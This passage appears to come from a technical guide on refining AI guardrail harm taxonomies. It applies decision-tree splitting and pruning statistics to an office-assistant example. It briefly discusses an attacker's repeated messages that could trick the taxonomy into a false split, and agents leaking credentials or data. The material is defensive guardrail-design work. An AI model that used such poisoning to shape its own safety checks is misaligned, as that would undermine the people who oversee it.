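Collecting more cases makes an estimate of reviewer agreement more precise but doesn't increase agreement. Suppose any two reviewers from the same pool, judging independently, disagree on 20% of the cases between two proposed leaves. The best performance a guardrail could achieve then depends on how the disagreements are spread across those cases.

If the 20% disagreement between reviewers comes from slips that could happen on any case, each reviewer departs from the usual answer with probability e, where 2e(1 − e) = 0.2, so e is about 11%. A guardrail that always gave the usual answer would then match a new reviewer 89% of the time. At the other extreme, 60% of the cases are clear and reviewers are equally likely to give either answer on the rest. The best possible guardrail then matches a new reviewer 80% of the time. Every other pattern gives a ceiling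 between 80% and 89%, and adding more examples can't raise it.

Majority votes work well against slips. With three reviewers, the error rate falls from 11% to about 3.5%. Voting does little for coin tosses, because a different panel would often return a different answer. Those cases need a clearer definition or no boundary at all. A team can find out which problem it has by giving the disputed cases to a second panel and checking whether the answers match.

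Voting can also hide the problem. Nandwana and colleagues accept a label when two of three experts agree. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of three people always agree, so the rule produces a label without showing how contested it was. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports a more informative check. Its developers relabelled data from many sources under one policy and removed the cases that flipped between safe and unsafe, about 10% of the data. Discarding disputed cases gives cleaner training data, but a test set without them will make the boundary look sharper than it is. A team should store the individual votes with each case.

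Disagreement also reduces the information gain of a split. A split that perfectly separated the 120 office-assistant cases into the 60 to block and the 60 to allow would gain 1 bit. If 11% of each group land in the wrong leaf, the gain falls to 0.49 bits. An ordinary decision tree mostly avoids this loss, because a test such as whether a payment exceeds 500 euros gives the same result for the same case every time. Applying a written category requires judgement, and errors can build up with depth. If reviewers chose the right branch 89% of the time at each of three levels, and their errors were independent, only 70% of cases would reach the right leaf.

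No single value of kappa suits every split, because confusing two leaves does more harm in some splits than in others. If the guardrail blocks everything in both leaves, a case in the wrong one distorts the statistics but doesn't change the verdict. If the guardrail blocks cases in one leaf and only asks the user to confirm those in the other, the same mistake changes what happens to the data. When leaves have different rules, a sensible minimum is for new reviewers to agree on the leaf about as well as they agree on the verdict.

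### The case for fine categories

Broad categories also have drawbacks, the most obvious being blunt rules. A company may want to block customer lists sent to private addresses but allow invoices sent to customers, and a single rule about sending data outside the company can't treat the two differently. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 21 classes for medical chatbots partly because different requests call for different safety thresholds. The guardrail in *YuFeng-XGuard* lets an operator set a separate confidence threshold for each category, which is useful only if the categories separate cases that deserve different treatment.

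Fine categories also help teams choose the right fix. A team that knows only that an agent leaked data can't tell whether to remove a malicious tool, filter the web pages the agent reads or restrict a user.

The best evidence that fine categories reduce needless blocks comes from *AgentDoG 1.5*, which trained one version of its 4B model to give only verdicts and another to also name the source, failure and harm. On ATBench, the verdict-only model was 72.4% accurate and the combined model 78.4%. The published precision and recall imply that the combined model wrongly flagged about 95 of the 503 safe records (19%), compared with about 178 (35%) for the verdict-only model. It also missed about 121 of the 497 unsafe records (24%), compared with about 98 (20%). If a guardrail blocked on these verdicts, using the combined model would nearly halve its false blocks but let more unsafe records through.

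The combined model usually got the fine labels wrong, naming the right risk source only 24.1% of the time and the right failure mode 9.5% of the time. Its developers say they didn't tune it for diagnosis, and they don't separate the effect of the categories from that of the extra training and reasoning. But the result suggests that fine labels can improve verdicts even when the model can't apply them reliably.

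Very fine categories are hard to test. The public test set from Nandwana and colleagues has 2,872 examples, but seven of its categories have five or fewer, and intellectual property violations have only one. A guardrail that catches only 55% of violations in a category would still catch all five violations in a five-example test about one time in twenty.

A team can therefore use two depths of the taxonomy at once. The guardrail's rules apply at the level where reviewers and models agree, and finer labels stay on the cases as notes for training and diagnosis. In the office assistant's tree, "careless sharing" could start as a note and become a leaf with its own rule only if a clearer definition gets reviewers to agree on when it applies.

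## Decide when there is enough evidence to split a category

Once reviewers agree on how to apply a proposed distinction, the team still has to decide whether enough cases support it. SafeHarbor can add a leaf after a single case. Researchers who grow decision trees from streams of data use a much stricter rule, under which most guardrails would need years to collect enough cases for a split.

### How a Hoeffding tree decides

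Domingos and Hulten, in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, introduced the Hoeffding tree in 2000. It reads each case once and splits a leaf only when the best distinction is clearly ahead of the next best:

1. A new case travels down the tree to a leaf. For each candidate distinction, the leaf keeps a count of how many cases with each label fell on each side.
2. After a set number of new cases, called the waiting period, the program uses the counts to calculate the information gain of every candidate. Leaving the leaf whole is also a candidate, with a gain of zero.
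3. The program subtracts the second-best gain from the best and compares the gap with a margin, ε, which shrinks as cases accumulate.
4. If the gap is larger than ε, the leaf splits on the best candidate and the new leaves start counting from zero. Otherwise the leaf waits for more cases.
5. Some candidates are so close that separating them would take an impractical number of cases. Once ε drops below a preset tie threshold, the program splits on whichever candidate is ahead.

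The margin comes from the Hoeffding bound, a limit on how far an average over n cases is likely to lie from its true value. If the cases are independent and each contributes a value within a range of width R, then with probability 1 − δ the true average is no more than ε below the observed one, where

ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / (2n)), which gives n = R² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

Here δ is the risk the team accepts of making a wrong choice. For information gain, R is the logarithm of the number of labels, so it is 1 bit when the labels are block and allow. Domingos and Hulten ran most of their tests with δ = 10⁻⁷, a tie threshold of 0.05 and a waiting period of 200 cases.

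| Labels | Gap between the top two (bits) | δ | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 806 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,224 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 10⁻⁷ | about 35,600 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of cases, whereas making δ 500,000 times smaller raises it only about fivefold. The last row is another reason to compute gain on verdicts rather than on category labels. (Domingos and Hulten's own worked example gives 380 cases for a gap of 0.1 at δ = 0.001. Their formula gives 345, and 380 comes from a two-sided version with ln(2/δ).)

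A leaf with five confirmed cases a week would need about three years to collect 806. If the office assistant's leaf then split by channel, the code-repository leaf would receive one case in six and need another 19 years to collect as many. Channel and recipient differ in gain by only 0.005 bits, so the formula requires more than 300,000 cases to choose between them, far more than the leaf could realistically collect.

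Thirty cases, the minimum in at least one guardrail, are weak evidence for splitting a category or for trusting a rule. Even at δ = 0.05, the smallest gap they can resolve is 0.22 bits. If a rule makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. That limit is 9.5% for 30 cases and 95% for a rule that users have confirmed once.

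The tie threshold needs care in a guardrail because it can split a leaf that has no real subdivisions. With two labels and δ = 10⁻⁷, ε falls to 0.05 after 3,224 cases, and the leaf then splits however small the gap is. Leaving the leaf whole rarely scores higher than splitting it, because almost any distinction has a gain slightly above zero by chance. In *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming Data*, De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi (2017) found that the tie rule caused most of the splits in their experiments, so they left it out.

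Domingos and Hulten had good reason to include the tie rule. With it, their tree grew to about 8,000 nodes and reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 65 nodes and 72.9% without it. But they had generated the data from a tree with 12,605 leaves, so there was nearly always another real distinction to find, whereas a leaf in a harm taxonomy may have none.

### Why the bound is only a heuristic here

The Hoeffding bound applies to averages, such as the share of cases in a leaf that the guardrail should block. Each case adds 0 or 1 to the count used to calculate that share, regardless of the other cases. Rutkowski, Pietruczuk and colleagues pointed out in *Decision trees for mining data streams based on the McDiarmid’s bound* (2013) that information gain is not this kind of average.

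Their counterexample can be adapted to a leaf with 120 cases, all labelled allow, and a candidate distinction that singles out one of them. The distinction's information gain is zero. If a reviewer changes that one case to block, the gain rises to 0.070 bits. If the gain were an average of 120 values with a range of 1, changing one case could move it by at most 0.008.

Rutkowski and colleagues replaced the Hoeffding bound with McDiarmid's inequality, which covers any function of independent cases, provided that there is a limit on how much one case can change the result. For information gain with K labels, the margin becomes

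ε = C √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), where C = 6(K log₂(en) + log₂(2n)) + 2 log₂ K.

This margin is far too wide for a guardrail. In one of their examples, 500,000 cases with three labels still leave an ε of 0.85 bits. With two labels and δ = 0.05, resolving a gap of 0.1 bits would take about 34 million cases, compared with 150 under the Hoeffding formula.

They also derived a margin for the Gini index, an alternative to entropy that measures how often two cases drawn at random from a leaf would have different labels. This margin requires about 9,600 cases for a gap of 0.1 at δ = 0.05. In their experiments with it, the tree often remained a single leaf on small datasets, and they had to bring back the tie threshold to make it grow. The choice of measure can also change how attributes rank. For the office assistant's 120 cases, recipient ranks slightly ahead of channel by the Gini index but behind it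 by information gain.

De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi found another error in the original rule. Each of the two gains can be off by ε, so the gap has to exceed 2ε, which quadruples the number of cases needed. For example, a gap of 0.1 bits at δ = 10⁻⁷ needs 3,224 cases instead of 806. They derived new margins for the true gain, but in their experiments they multiplied the margin by a constant tuned to each dataset, typically about 0.005, so the formula's guarantee no longer applied.

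Hoeffding trees often predict well anyway. Jaworski, Duda and Rutkowski (2017) call them effective but "a purely heuristic procedure" in *New splitting criteria for decision trees in stationary data streams*. Tatti (2026) also treats the bound as a heuristic in *Approximating splits for decision trees quickly in sparse data streams*. A guardrail team can use the formula to estimate roughly how much more evidence it needs, but shouldn't report 1 − δ as the probability that a split is right.

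Two other calculations suit small leaves better. One is the likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether a distinction chosen in advance has any relation to the verdicts. Its statistic is 2 ln 2 × n × gain, which follows a chi-squared distribution when there is no relation and the leaves are reasonably large. For the channel split it is 1.386 × 120 × 0.158, or about 26, and chance would produce a value that large about twice in a million tries. So 120 cases are plenty to show that channel matters, but far too few to show that it matters more than recipient.

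The other calculation, which Matuszyk, Krempl and Spiliopoulou use in *Correcting the Usage of the Hoeffding Inequality in Stream Mining*, judges splits by classification error. They chose it to satisfy the conditions of the bound rather than to improve accuracy. De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi object that this criterion gives no credit to a split unless the new leaves have different majority verdicts. This matters less for a guardrail, because a split that leaves every verdict the same may help with diagnosis but doesn't change what the guardrail blocks.

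Suppose the team fixes a verdict for each channel and scores both the old and new rules on fresh cases. The difference in correctness on each case is −1, 0 or 1, so the overall difference in accuracy is an average of values with a range of 2. If the new rules are right 20 percentage points more often, as they were on the original 120 cases, about 150 fresh cases are enough at δ = 0.05. Collecting them at five a week takes seven months.

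### Count campaigns, not messages

All these calculations assume independent cases. Domingos and Hulten also assume that the mix of cases doesn't change and that cases arrive in random order, and they recommend shuffling cases that don't. *An Eager Splitting Strategy for Online Decision Trees in Ensembles* (Manapragada, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) notes that the assumption of independent cases from an unchanging source usually fails in streams.

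Shuffling can't fix the problem with the office assistant's backup requests. At δ = 0.05 and n = 120, the backup split beats the channel split by 0.15 bits, more than the Hoeffding margin of 0.11 bits, so the rule would approve the split on the attacker's wording. The likelihood-ratio test would also approve it, with odds against chance of more than a trillion to one.

Neither result holds if the attacker's campaign counts as one case instead of thirty. The leaf then has 91 cases, and the gain of the backup split falls from 0.31 bits to 0.017. The guardrail should block 31 of those 91 cases, or about a third, so a single case that should be blocked could easily be chance and leaves the split almost nothing to explain.

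A team should group cases before testing a split, for example by account, sending address, or near-identical wording within a few days. The grouping takes judgement, and an attacker with many accounts can defeat it. A simple safeguard is to repeat the test without the largest group. If the split no longer passes, the evidence for it depended on that group.

### Allow for the number of tests

A program that checks for splits every week will find some false ones by chance. Suppose the office assistant's taxonomy has 20 leaves and the program tests ten distinctions in each leaf every week. That makes 10,400 tests over 52 weeks, and at a 5% significance level about 520 of them would support a split even if no distinction were real.

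Many of those 520 false approvals would be repeats, because each week's test reuses the earlier cases. A worthless distinction that gets 52 evenly spaced checks on growing data has about a 32% chance of passing at least once. If each leaf has ten unrelated candidates, 98% of leaves would get at least one false approval within a year and split for no reason.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. For a 5% risk over the whole year, each test has to pass at 0.05 / 10,400, or about 0.000005. In the Hoeffding formula, this raises the number of cases needed for a gap of 0.1 bits from 150 to 613. Domingos and Hulten's δ of 10⁻⁷ is stricter and would cover 500,000 tests at the same overall risk. The channel split, with a p-value of two in a million, passes the corrected likelihood-ratio test as long as its cases are independent.

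A guardrail needs checking indefinitely, so dividing the total risk among a fixed number of checks eventually leaves none for later ones. The team can instead give the kth check 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total risk. These shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) never add up to more than 1. De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi build a similar schedule into their margin, which becomes stricter as the number of candidates, the depth of the leaf and the number of cases seen so far increase.

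Checking less often also reduces the number of chances for a false split in a guardrail. Quarterly checks would cut the 10,400 tests to 800 and lose little, since a leaf with five cases a week changes slowly. Domingos and Hulten originally introduced the waiting period between checks to save computing time.

All of these corrections require knowing how many distinctions the program considered. Domingos and Hulten compare only the top two candidates and assume that the rest are far behind. *Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (Manapragada, Webb and Salehi, 2018) points out that some other candidate is more likely to be better as the number of candidates grows. When a language model proposes the distinctions, nobody can count the candidates.

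The team should write down the proposed distinction and then test it only on cases that arrive afterwards. Each written proposal then counts as one candidate, however many phrases the model passed over. The team should also combine proposals that differ only in wording. "Mentions a backup" and "refers to a backup job" would pick out nearly the same cases, so neither would ever take a clear lead under the Hoeffding rule.

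### Cautious and eager splitting

Manapragada and colleagues modified the Hoeffding tree to split as soon as the best distinction is better than no split, rather than when it beats the runner-up. The modified tree replaces the split later if a better one emerges. In a small example from the 2020 paper on ensembles, the modified tree makes its first split after eight or nine cases, and the original after about 69.

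The eager tree did better on most of the 12 large datasets in the 2018 comparison. It lost narrowly on three, all from physics simulations, and Manapragada and colleagues suspect overfitting there. They expect eager splitting to have an advantage when the leading distinctions are useful but nearly equal, because the cautious tree then takes a long time to split. The office assistant's choice between channel and recipient fits that description.

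Some evidence also supports waiting for more data before splitting. When Domingos and Hulten lowered δ from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, their tree had about 30% fewer nodes and 2.3% higher accuracy. Its lead over an ordinary decision tree also widened as they added errors to the training data, which matters for safety labels because reviewers often disagree.

A newer approach uses a change in the leaf to decide when to split it. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026) tested several kinds of tree in ensembles of 100 trees that vote on each case. Trees that split only when a detector found a change in their errors or labels beat the standard Hoeffding tree in about 40% of comparisons on real data. Trees that combined the detector with regular Hoeffding checks beat it in 63% or 75%, depending on what the detector monitored.

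Those results only partly apply to guardrails. The gains were largest on datasets with many classes, up to 16 percentage points, but close to zero on datasets with two classes, and a guardrail's verdict usually has two. An ensemble can also tolerate a bad split in one tree because the other 99 outvote it. A guardrail has a single taxonomy, and people have to read it, write rules for it and compare its monthly totals, so a bad split is harder to undo than in any of these experiments.

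Delaying a split also leads to errors. In the office assistant's original cases, a single verdict for the whole leaf is right 50% of the time, while separate verdicts by channel are right 70% of the time. If those rates held for new cases, waiting for 806 of them before splitting would mean about 160 avoidable errors.

A reasonable compromise is to use the eager comparison to decide whether to split, and to let people choose between nearly tied candidates. The best candidate should beat leaving the category whole on fresh, grouped cases, at a significance level corrected for the number of tests. If channel and recipient both pass, the team can pick the one that reviewers apply more consistently or that gives clearer rules, and then keep it. A lead of 0.005 bits would no longer determine which split is used, so one changed verdict could not reverse the choice.

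Teams can also shorten the wait by choosing which cases reviewers label. De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi request labels mainly in leaves whose majority verdict is still in doubt because the share of cases to block is within a Hoeffding margin of one half. The bound is valid here because the share is an average. Without a correction for repeated checks, the margin at δ = 0.05 is √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). With this margin, the majority verdict is settled for the e-mail and code-repository leaves, but not for sharing links, which have 24 of 40 cases to block.

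In their experiments, a small fraction of the labels was typically enough to get close to the accuracy they got with all of them. They still request some labels in settled leaves, and a guardrail team should too, in case the right verdict changes. The team should pick cases at random within each leaf, because the leaf's error rate will look worse than it is if reviewers see only the cases that users complained about.

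### Rare and severe harms

Information gain is a poor criterion for splitting off rare harms. Suppose the office assistant reveals the company's bank credentials in four of every 1,000 cases in a leaf, and the guardrail should block half the cases in the leaf, including every such leak. Separating the leaks gains only 0.004 bits. Under the Hoeffding formula at δ = 0.05, showing that this gain is above zero takes about 93,000 cases, including about 370 leaks. If the leaks were half as common, it would take twice as many leaks.

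The likelihood-ratio test needs fewer leaks, but still too many. If leaks were unrelated to the verdict, each would have an even chance of being a case to block, so 18 in a row would have to be cases to block before the probability fell below the corrected level of 0.000005. At five cases a week, 18 leaks would take 17 years, and no company should wait that long. Gain also ignores severity, since a leaked bank password and a misdirected lunch menu each count as one case to block.

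The stream-learning papers offer little help because Domingos and Hulten left rare classes and errors of unequal severity to future work, and Assis and colleagues excluded ensembles designed for imbalanced data from their comparison. That leaves three options, each with its own risk.

A team can use evidence from the parent category to estimate what share of a new leaf's cases should be blocked. If k of the leaf's n cases should be blocked and the parent's share is p, the estimate is (k + mp) / (n + m), where m is the number of cases the parent's record counts as. With p = 0.5 and m = 10, three cases that should all be blocked give an estimate of 62%, and twenty give 83%. A larger m makes sense when the parent's existing leaves have similar shares.

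Domingos and Hulten similarly estimate a new leaf's likely errors from its parent's counts. This prevents an estimate of 100% based on only three cases, but it also pulls the estimate for an unusually dangerous leaf towards that of the ordinary cases around it. A team can use the method to estimate how often a harm occurs, or to give a new leaf its parent's rule initially. It should not use the estimate to relax a rule against a severe harm.

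A language model can turn four real leaks into a hundred synthetic variations. These are useful for drafting a rule and checking whether it catches a reworded request, but they add no evidence about how common the harm is or whether it needs its own leaf. In the example above, adding 96 synthetic leaks to the 1,000 real cases would raise the gain from 0.004 bits to 0.086. That is well above the margin of 0.037 at δ = 0.05, so the split would pass because of text the team had generated itself.

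Synthetic cases should be labeled and left out of the counts used to decide whether to split a category. All variations of one real case should be kept together, either in the set used to write the rule or in the set used to test it. Otherwise, the test will contain near copies of cases the rule's author has already seen.

For the most severe harms, a person should be able to add a category on grounds other than frequency, such as one serious incident, a legal duty or a known weakness in a tool the agent uses. That decision should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, rather than on statistical significance. If missing a leak does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate request, blocking is the better choice whenever the chance of a leak is above about 0.1%.

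The person who adds the category should record the reason and a review date, so that a later clean-up doesn't delete the category just because it is nearly empty. The category should still pass the reviewer-agreement test. Its false-block rate can be measured even when its false-allow rate can't, because legitimate requests that resemble the harm are usually easy to find. If the guardrail blocks none of 300 independently chosen requests of this kind, the false-block rate for such requests is below 1% with 95% confidence.

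## Remove categories that only fit past cases

Strict tests for splitting keep out many bad categories, but some still get through, and others stop being useful when an attack ends. A self-refining taxonomy therefore needs a way to remove categories as well as add them. SafeHarbor, for example, has no way to remove them. Research on decision trees offers several pruning rules, which differ in the cases they need and in which useful leaves they tend to remove by mistake.

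### Why the tree keeps growing

Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, found that decision trees often keep growing as training data is added, even after accuracy has stopped improving. They tested five pruning methods on 19 public datasets. For each dataset, they built trees from 5% of the available cases, then 10%, and so on up to all of them. They then found the point where accuracy came within 1% of its final level and checked whether the tree kept growing after it.

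With the default pruning method of C4.5, a widely used tree-learning program, accuracy levelled off early in 16 of the 19 datasets, while tree size kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of cases. Oates and Jensen report that trees built at the levelling-off point were 38% smaller on average than trees built from all the data, and lost less than 0.2% in accuracy. The smaller tree was more accurate in eight of the 16 datasets and less accurate in the other eight.

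The extra leaves come from fitting noise. Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2001), in *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning*, worked out the simplest case, in which the labels have nothing to do with the attribute that the tree splits on. To fit t cases perfectly, the tree needs a new leaf every time the label changes along that attribute. If a share p of the cases has one of the two labels, the expected number of leaves is

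2(t − 1)p(1 − p) + 1.

Suppose a program tried to explain the office assistant's verdicts by the time of day, which had no bearing on them. If half the cases should be blocked, the program would need about 60 leaves to fit 120 cases and about 600 to fit 1,200, and none of those leaves would help it judge a new request.

A pruning method that only counts errors on held-out cases often fails to remove all the categories that only fit past cases. For example, a subtree with ten branches is worthless if the guardrail should block 60% of requests in every branch. If nine held-out cases reach each branch, any one branch has a 27% chance of containing more cases to allow than to block. When that happens, giving the branch its own verdict reduces the errors on its nine cases, so the method keeps it. The chance that all ten branches collapse into one leaf is only about 4.5%. With twenty branches and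 nine cases in each, it is 0.2%.

Elomaa and Kääriäinen prove a general bound of this kind, in which the chance of removing the whole subtree falls exponentially as the tree and the held-out set grow together. They do not prove that this explains the growth of real trees, because that depends on the tree's shape, which in turn depends on how the program chose its splits.

A growing list of categories is poor evidence that attackers are inventing new harms. A team can check by rebuilding the taxonomy from a random half of its cases. If the smaller taxonomy classifies new requests as well as the full one, most of the extra categories are probably noise. Oates and Jensen recommend comparing any method of removing data with random removal. When they made this comparison for one published data-cleaning method, they found that much of its effect on tree size came from having fewer cases.

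### What each pruning method compares

Reduced-error pruning uses cases held out from building the tree. Working from the bottom up, it compares the errors each category's subcategories make on these cases with the errors a single leaf would make with the majority verdict. It keeps the subcategories only if they make fewer errors. Each case reaches exactly one leaf, so errors in different branches add up, and the best choice in every branch gives the best tree overall. Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro (1997), in *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Pruning Decision Trees*, use this fact to prove that the method finds the smallest of the prunings that are most accurate on the held-out cases.

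The method removes the office assistant's backup split. On the 120 fresh cases, blocking every request that mentions a backup and allowing the rest makes 60 errors, and so does giving the whole leaf a single verdict. When the error counts are equal, the method keeps the smaller tree.

The weakness of reduced error pruning is that it ignores all the evidence used to build the tree. Elomaa and Kääriäinen point out that it always deletes a branch that no held-out case reaches, so rare special cases can disappear with no evidence against them. If bank-credential leaks make up four in every 1,000 cases in a leaf, a held-out set of 120 cases from that leaf has a 62% chance of containing none. The team would need about 750 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

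Cost-complexity pruning charges a penalty for each leaf. For every category with subcategories, it calculates

saving per added leaf = (errors of the single leaf − errors of the subcategories) / (number of subcategory leaves − 1).

The office assistant's e-mail leaf has 60 cases, of which the guardrail should block 18. Allowing everything makes 18 errors. Suppose the program has divided this leaf by type of recipient:

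| New leaf | To block | To allow | Verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 5 | 25 | Allow | 5 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 13 | Allow | 3 |
| Private addresses | 10 | 4 | Block | 4 |

The three leaves make 12 errors, so the split prevents (18 − 12) / (3 − 1) = 3 errors per added leaf. The method removes the split if the penalty is above 3.

The method chooses the penalty by gradually raising it, which produces a series of smaller and smaller trees, and picking the tree with the fewest errors on held-out cases. Cross-validation can replace the held-out set by building several trees, each without a different part of the data, and testing each on the part left out. An optional rule takes the smallest tree whose error rate is within one standard error of the lowest. If the best taxonomy is wrong on 25% of 120 held-out cases, one standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the rule would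 accept a smaller taxonomy that made four more errors.

It matters whether the penalty is a number of errors or a share of the cases. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, use a share, λ, and look for the tree with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

Three errors in 120 cases correspond to a λ of 0.025. With two labels, a single leaf gets at most half the cases wrong, so a tree with more than 1 + 0.5 / 0.025 = 21 leaves can't be worth its penalty, however many cases arrive. If the team kept the penalty at three errors instead, that limit would rise to 201 leaves at 1,200 cases. Setting the penalty as a share of cases is better for stopping growth, but it prevents rare categories from having subcategories. Hu and colleagues show that in the best tree, any category that is divided must receive at least 2λ of all cases, which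 is 5% here.

Pessimistic pruning needs no held-out cases. It counts errors on the cases used to build the tree and adds half an error for each leaf. It keeps the subcategories only if their corrected total plus one standard error is below the corrected total for a single leaf that replaces them. For the recipient split, the subcategories come to 13.5 + 3.2 = 16.7 and the single leaf to 18.5, so the split stays.

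The backup split also stays, at 31 + 4.8 = 35.8 with the split against 60.5 without it, although it is worthless on new cases. If the team first counts the attacker's campaign as one case, the comparison becomes 35.5 against 31.5 and the method removes the split. The result of pruning on the original cases therefore depends heavily on whether the team groups related messages first. Esposito and colleagues also object that the half error has no statistical justification and is only a fixed penalty per leaf, which suits some problems and not others.

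Minimum description length pruning uses the same cases but treats the tree as a way of compressing the labels. The total length is the length of the tree's description plus the length of the corrections for its mistakes, and a split stays only if it shortens the total. Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal (1995), in *MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning*, let the user set a different penalty for each kind of mistake. On each of seven datasets, their method's error rate was within 1 percentage point of the best of the four methods they compared, and its trees were much smaller than those from pessimistic pruning.

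Cost-complexity pruning gave the smallest trees in that comparison. On one dataset it left about 5 nodes where pessimistic pruning left 54, and its error rate was slightly lower (14.9% against 15.8%). On a letter-recognition dataset, though, the largest tree did best. Cost-complexity pruning also took nearly ten times as long, because cross-validation builds extra trees. That extra work would be significant for a guardrail whose categories come from a language model.

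Esposito and colleagues ran 3,375 experiments on how much each pruning method cuts. Reduced-error pruning and the one-standard-error rule tended to cut too much, while C4.5's default method, a relative of pessimistic pruning, tended to cut too little. Cutting too much is compatible with the finding that reduced-error pruning leaves noise in place. The method doesn't penalize size and relies on small samples, so it can keep a worthless branch and delete a useful one in the same pass.

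They also concluded that setting cases aside just for pruning is generally not the best strategy, since it leaves fewer for building the tree. That advice probably doesn't carry over to guardrails, because a language model that has read the cases can word a category to fit them almost perfectly, and a penalty of half an error per leaf corrects only slightly for that. Combining held-out cases with a penalty per leaf looks safer.

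### A guarantee for pruning without held-out cases

Kearns and Mansour (1998), in *A Fast, Bottom-Up Decision Tree Pruning Algorithm with Near-Optimal Generalization*, replaced the fixed charge with one that depends on how much evidence each category has. Their algorithm removes the subcategories of a category when

error rate with subcategories + α ≥ error rate as a single leaf,

where both rates come from the cases that built the tree, and

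α = c √(((ℓ + s) ln n + ln(m/δ)) / mᵥ).

Here ℓ is the category's depth, s is the number of nodes in its subtree, and n is the number of yes-or-no distinctions the program could have used. The sample has m cases, of which mᵥ reach this category. c is a constant greater than 1, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The penalty rises with the size of the subtree and the number of available distinctions, and it falls as more cases reach the category.

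They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pruned tree's true error rate exceeds that of the best possible pruning by at most an amount that grows like √(s*/m), where s* is the size of the best pruning. (The full bound also includes depth and logarithmic factors.) In a second theorem, they show that if a much smaller tree is almost as accurate as the best one, the bound depends mainly on the smaller tree's size.

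The proof depends on α being as large as the likely gap between an observed error rate and the true one. With high probability, the algorithm then removes everything that the best pruning would remove. All its extra error comes from removing too much, and each wrong removal adds little error because the observed benefit of keeping that part was less than α.

The charge is far too high to use unchanged for the office assistant. Dividing the e-mail leaf by recipient lowers its error rate by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 20%, but the charge is 60 points with ten candidate distinctions, δ = 0.05 and c = 1. It would not fall to 10 points until about 2,500 e-mail cases had arrived. A team would have to scale the charge down, as De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi did with their splitting margin, and would then lose the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed list of distinctions, and it ensures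 only a good pruning of the tree supplied, which may lack a useful category because nobody proposed it.

The form of the rule is still worth adopting. Each decision uses only the cases that reach one category, so a reviewer can check it without studying the rest of the taxonomy. Kearns and Mansour warn against comparing totals for the whole tree, because the complexity of one bad subtree can look negligible next to the rest, leaving the subtree in place.

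### Weigh errors by the harm they do

A penalty that grows as cases become scarcer disadvantages rare categories most. Counting all errors equally makes this worse because, like information gain, it ignores severity.

In one of the datasets that Esposito and colleagues used, heart-disease records from Switzerland, one of the two outcomes accounted for only 6.5% of cases. The trees they grew were less accurate than predicting the common outcome every time, so pruning them to a single leaf improved accuracy. If 6.5% of a guardrail's requests were thefts, the same kind of pruning could produce a guardrail that allows every request, which would be right 93.5% of the time but stop no thefts.

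The team can fix this by weighting errors before pruning. Suppose one of the 18 thefts in the e-mail leaf was the company's payroll file going to a private address, and the team counts missing it as 20 ordinary errors. The single leaf now has a weighted error of 17 + 20 = 37. The three recipient leaves still have a total of 12, because the theft is classified correctly in the leaf for private addresses. The split now reduces the weighted error by (37 − 12) / 2 = 12.5 per added leaf, so a penalty slightly above 3 no longer removes it.

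If the payroll theft were weighted still more heavily, the single leaf's verdict would eventually change to blocking everything. Blocking all 60 e-mails makes 42 errors, one for each legitimate message. Once the theft counts for more than 25 errors, blocking everything gives the lower weighted total, and the saving from the split stops rising at (42 − 12) / 2 = 15. The case for the narrow category is then that it avoids needlessly blocking 38 legitimate e-mails, although it misses eight lesser thefts.

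The team should settle the weights before it sees which categories they would keep. Otherwise people will be tempted to adjust a weight until a favourite category stays. The team can set each weight by asking how many legitimate requests the company would accept blocking to prevent one such leak. A second reviewer should also confirm every heavily weighted case, since a single wrong label could keep a bad leaf in the taxonomy.

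Giving severe harms more weight doesn't protect a leaf if the pruning cases contain no example of its harm. If a person added a leaf because the harm is severe, the program should only be able to propose deleting it, and a person should decide after checking whether the recorded reason still applies. It may no longer apply if, for example, the company has withdrawn the tool that made the leak possible.

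### Pruning written definitions and rules

In a guardrail that runs on a language model, pruning means editing text. The team can merge two definitions, drop an exemption or shorten a list of rules. Merging all of a category's subcategories into it is the closest match to pruning a tree.

With written categories, it is possible to merge some children and keep the others, which the tree methods above don't allow. Mehta and colleagues list this kind of partial pruning as future work. In the e-mail example, the leaves for customers and suppliers both allow everything and make eight errors between them, and one merged leaf for business contacts would make the same eight. The private-address leaf accounts for the whole saving of six errors, and after the merge that saving requires only one added leaf. With a penalty of 4, the all-or-nothing rule would have deleted this useful leaf along with the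 distinction between customers and suppliers, which saved no errors.

This merge is safe because both leaves have the same verdict and the merged leaf covers exactly the cases the two leaves covered. A loosely worded definition can easily break the second condition. For example, a language model asked to combine "customers" and "suppliers" might write "external partners", which could also include a freelancer's private address. The guardrail would then allow requests that it used to block. A team should also test a merged definition on cases from neighbouring categories.

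An exemption works like a small leaf whose verdict is the opposite of its parent's. Liu and colleagues tested SafeHarbor without exemptions, and the result suggests that the exemptions were worth having as a group. The test can't show which ones fit only past cases, so a team has to test each exemption individually to find them.

Shorter lists of rules can also work well. In Broadhurst and colleagues' experiment, the six remaining rules worked well on new conversations. But the language model reworded rules as well as deleting them, so we can't tell from the scores how much the deletions contributed. To measure that, a team would have to delete rules without rewording the rest, then test the original and shortened lists on the same held-out cases.

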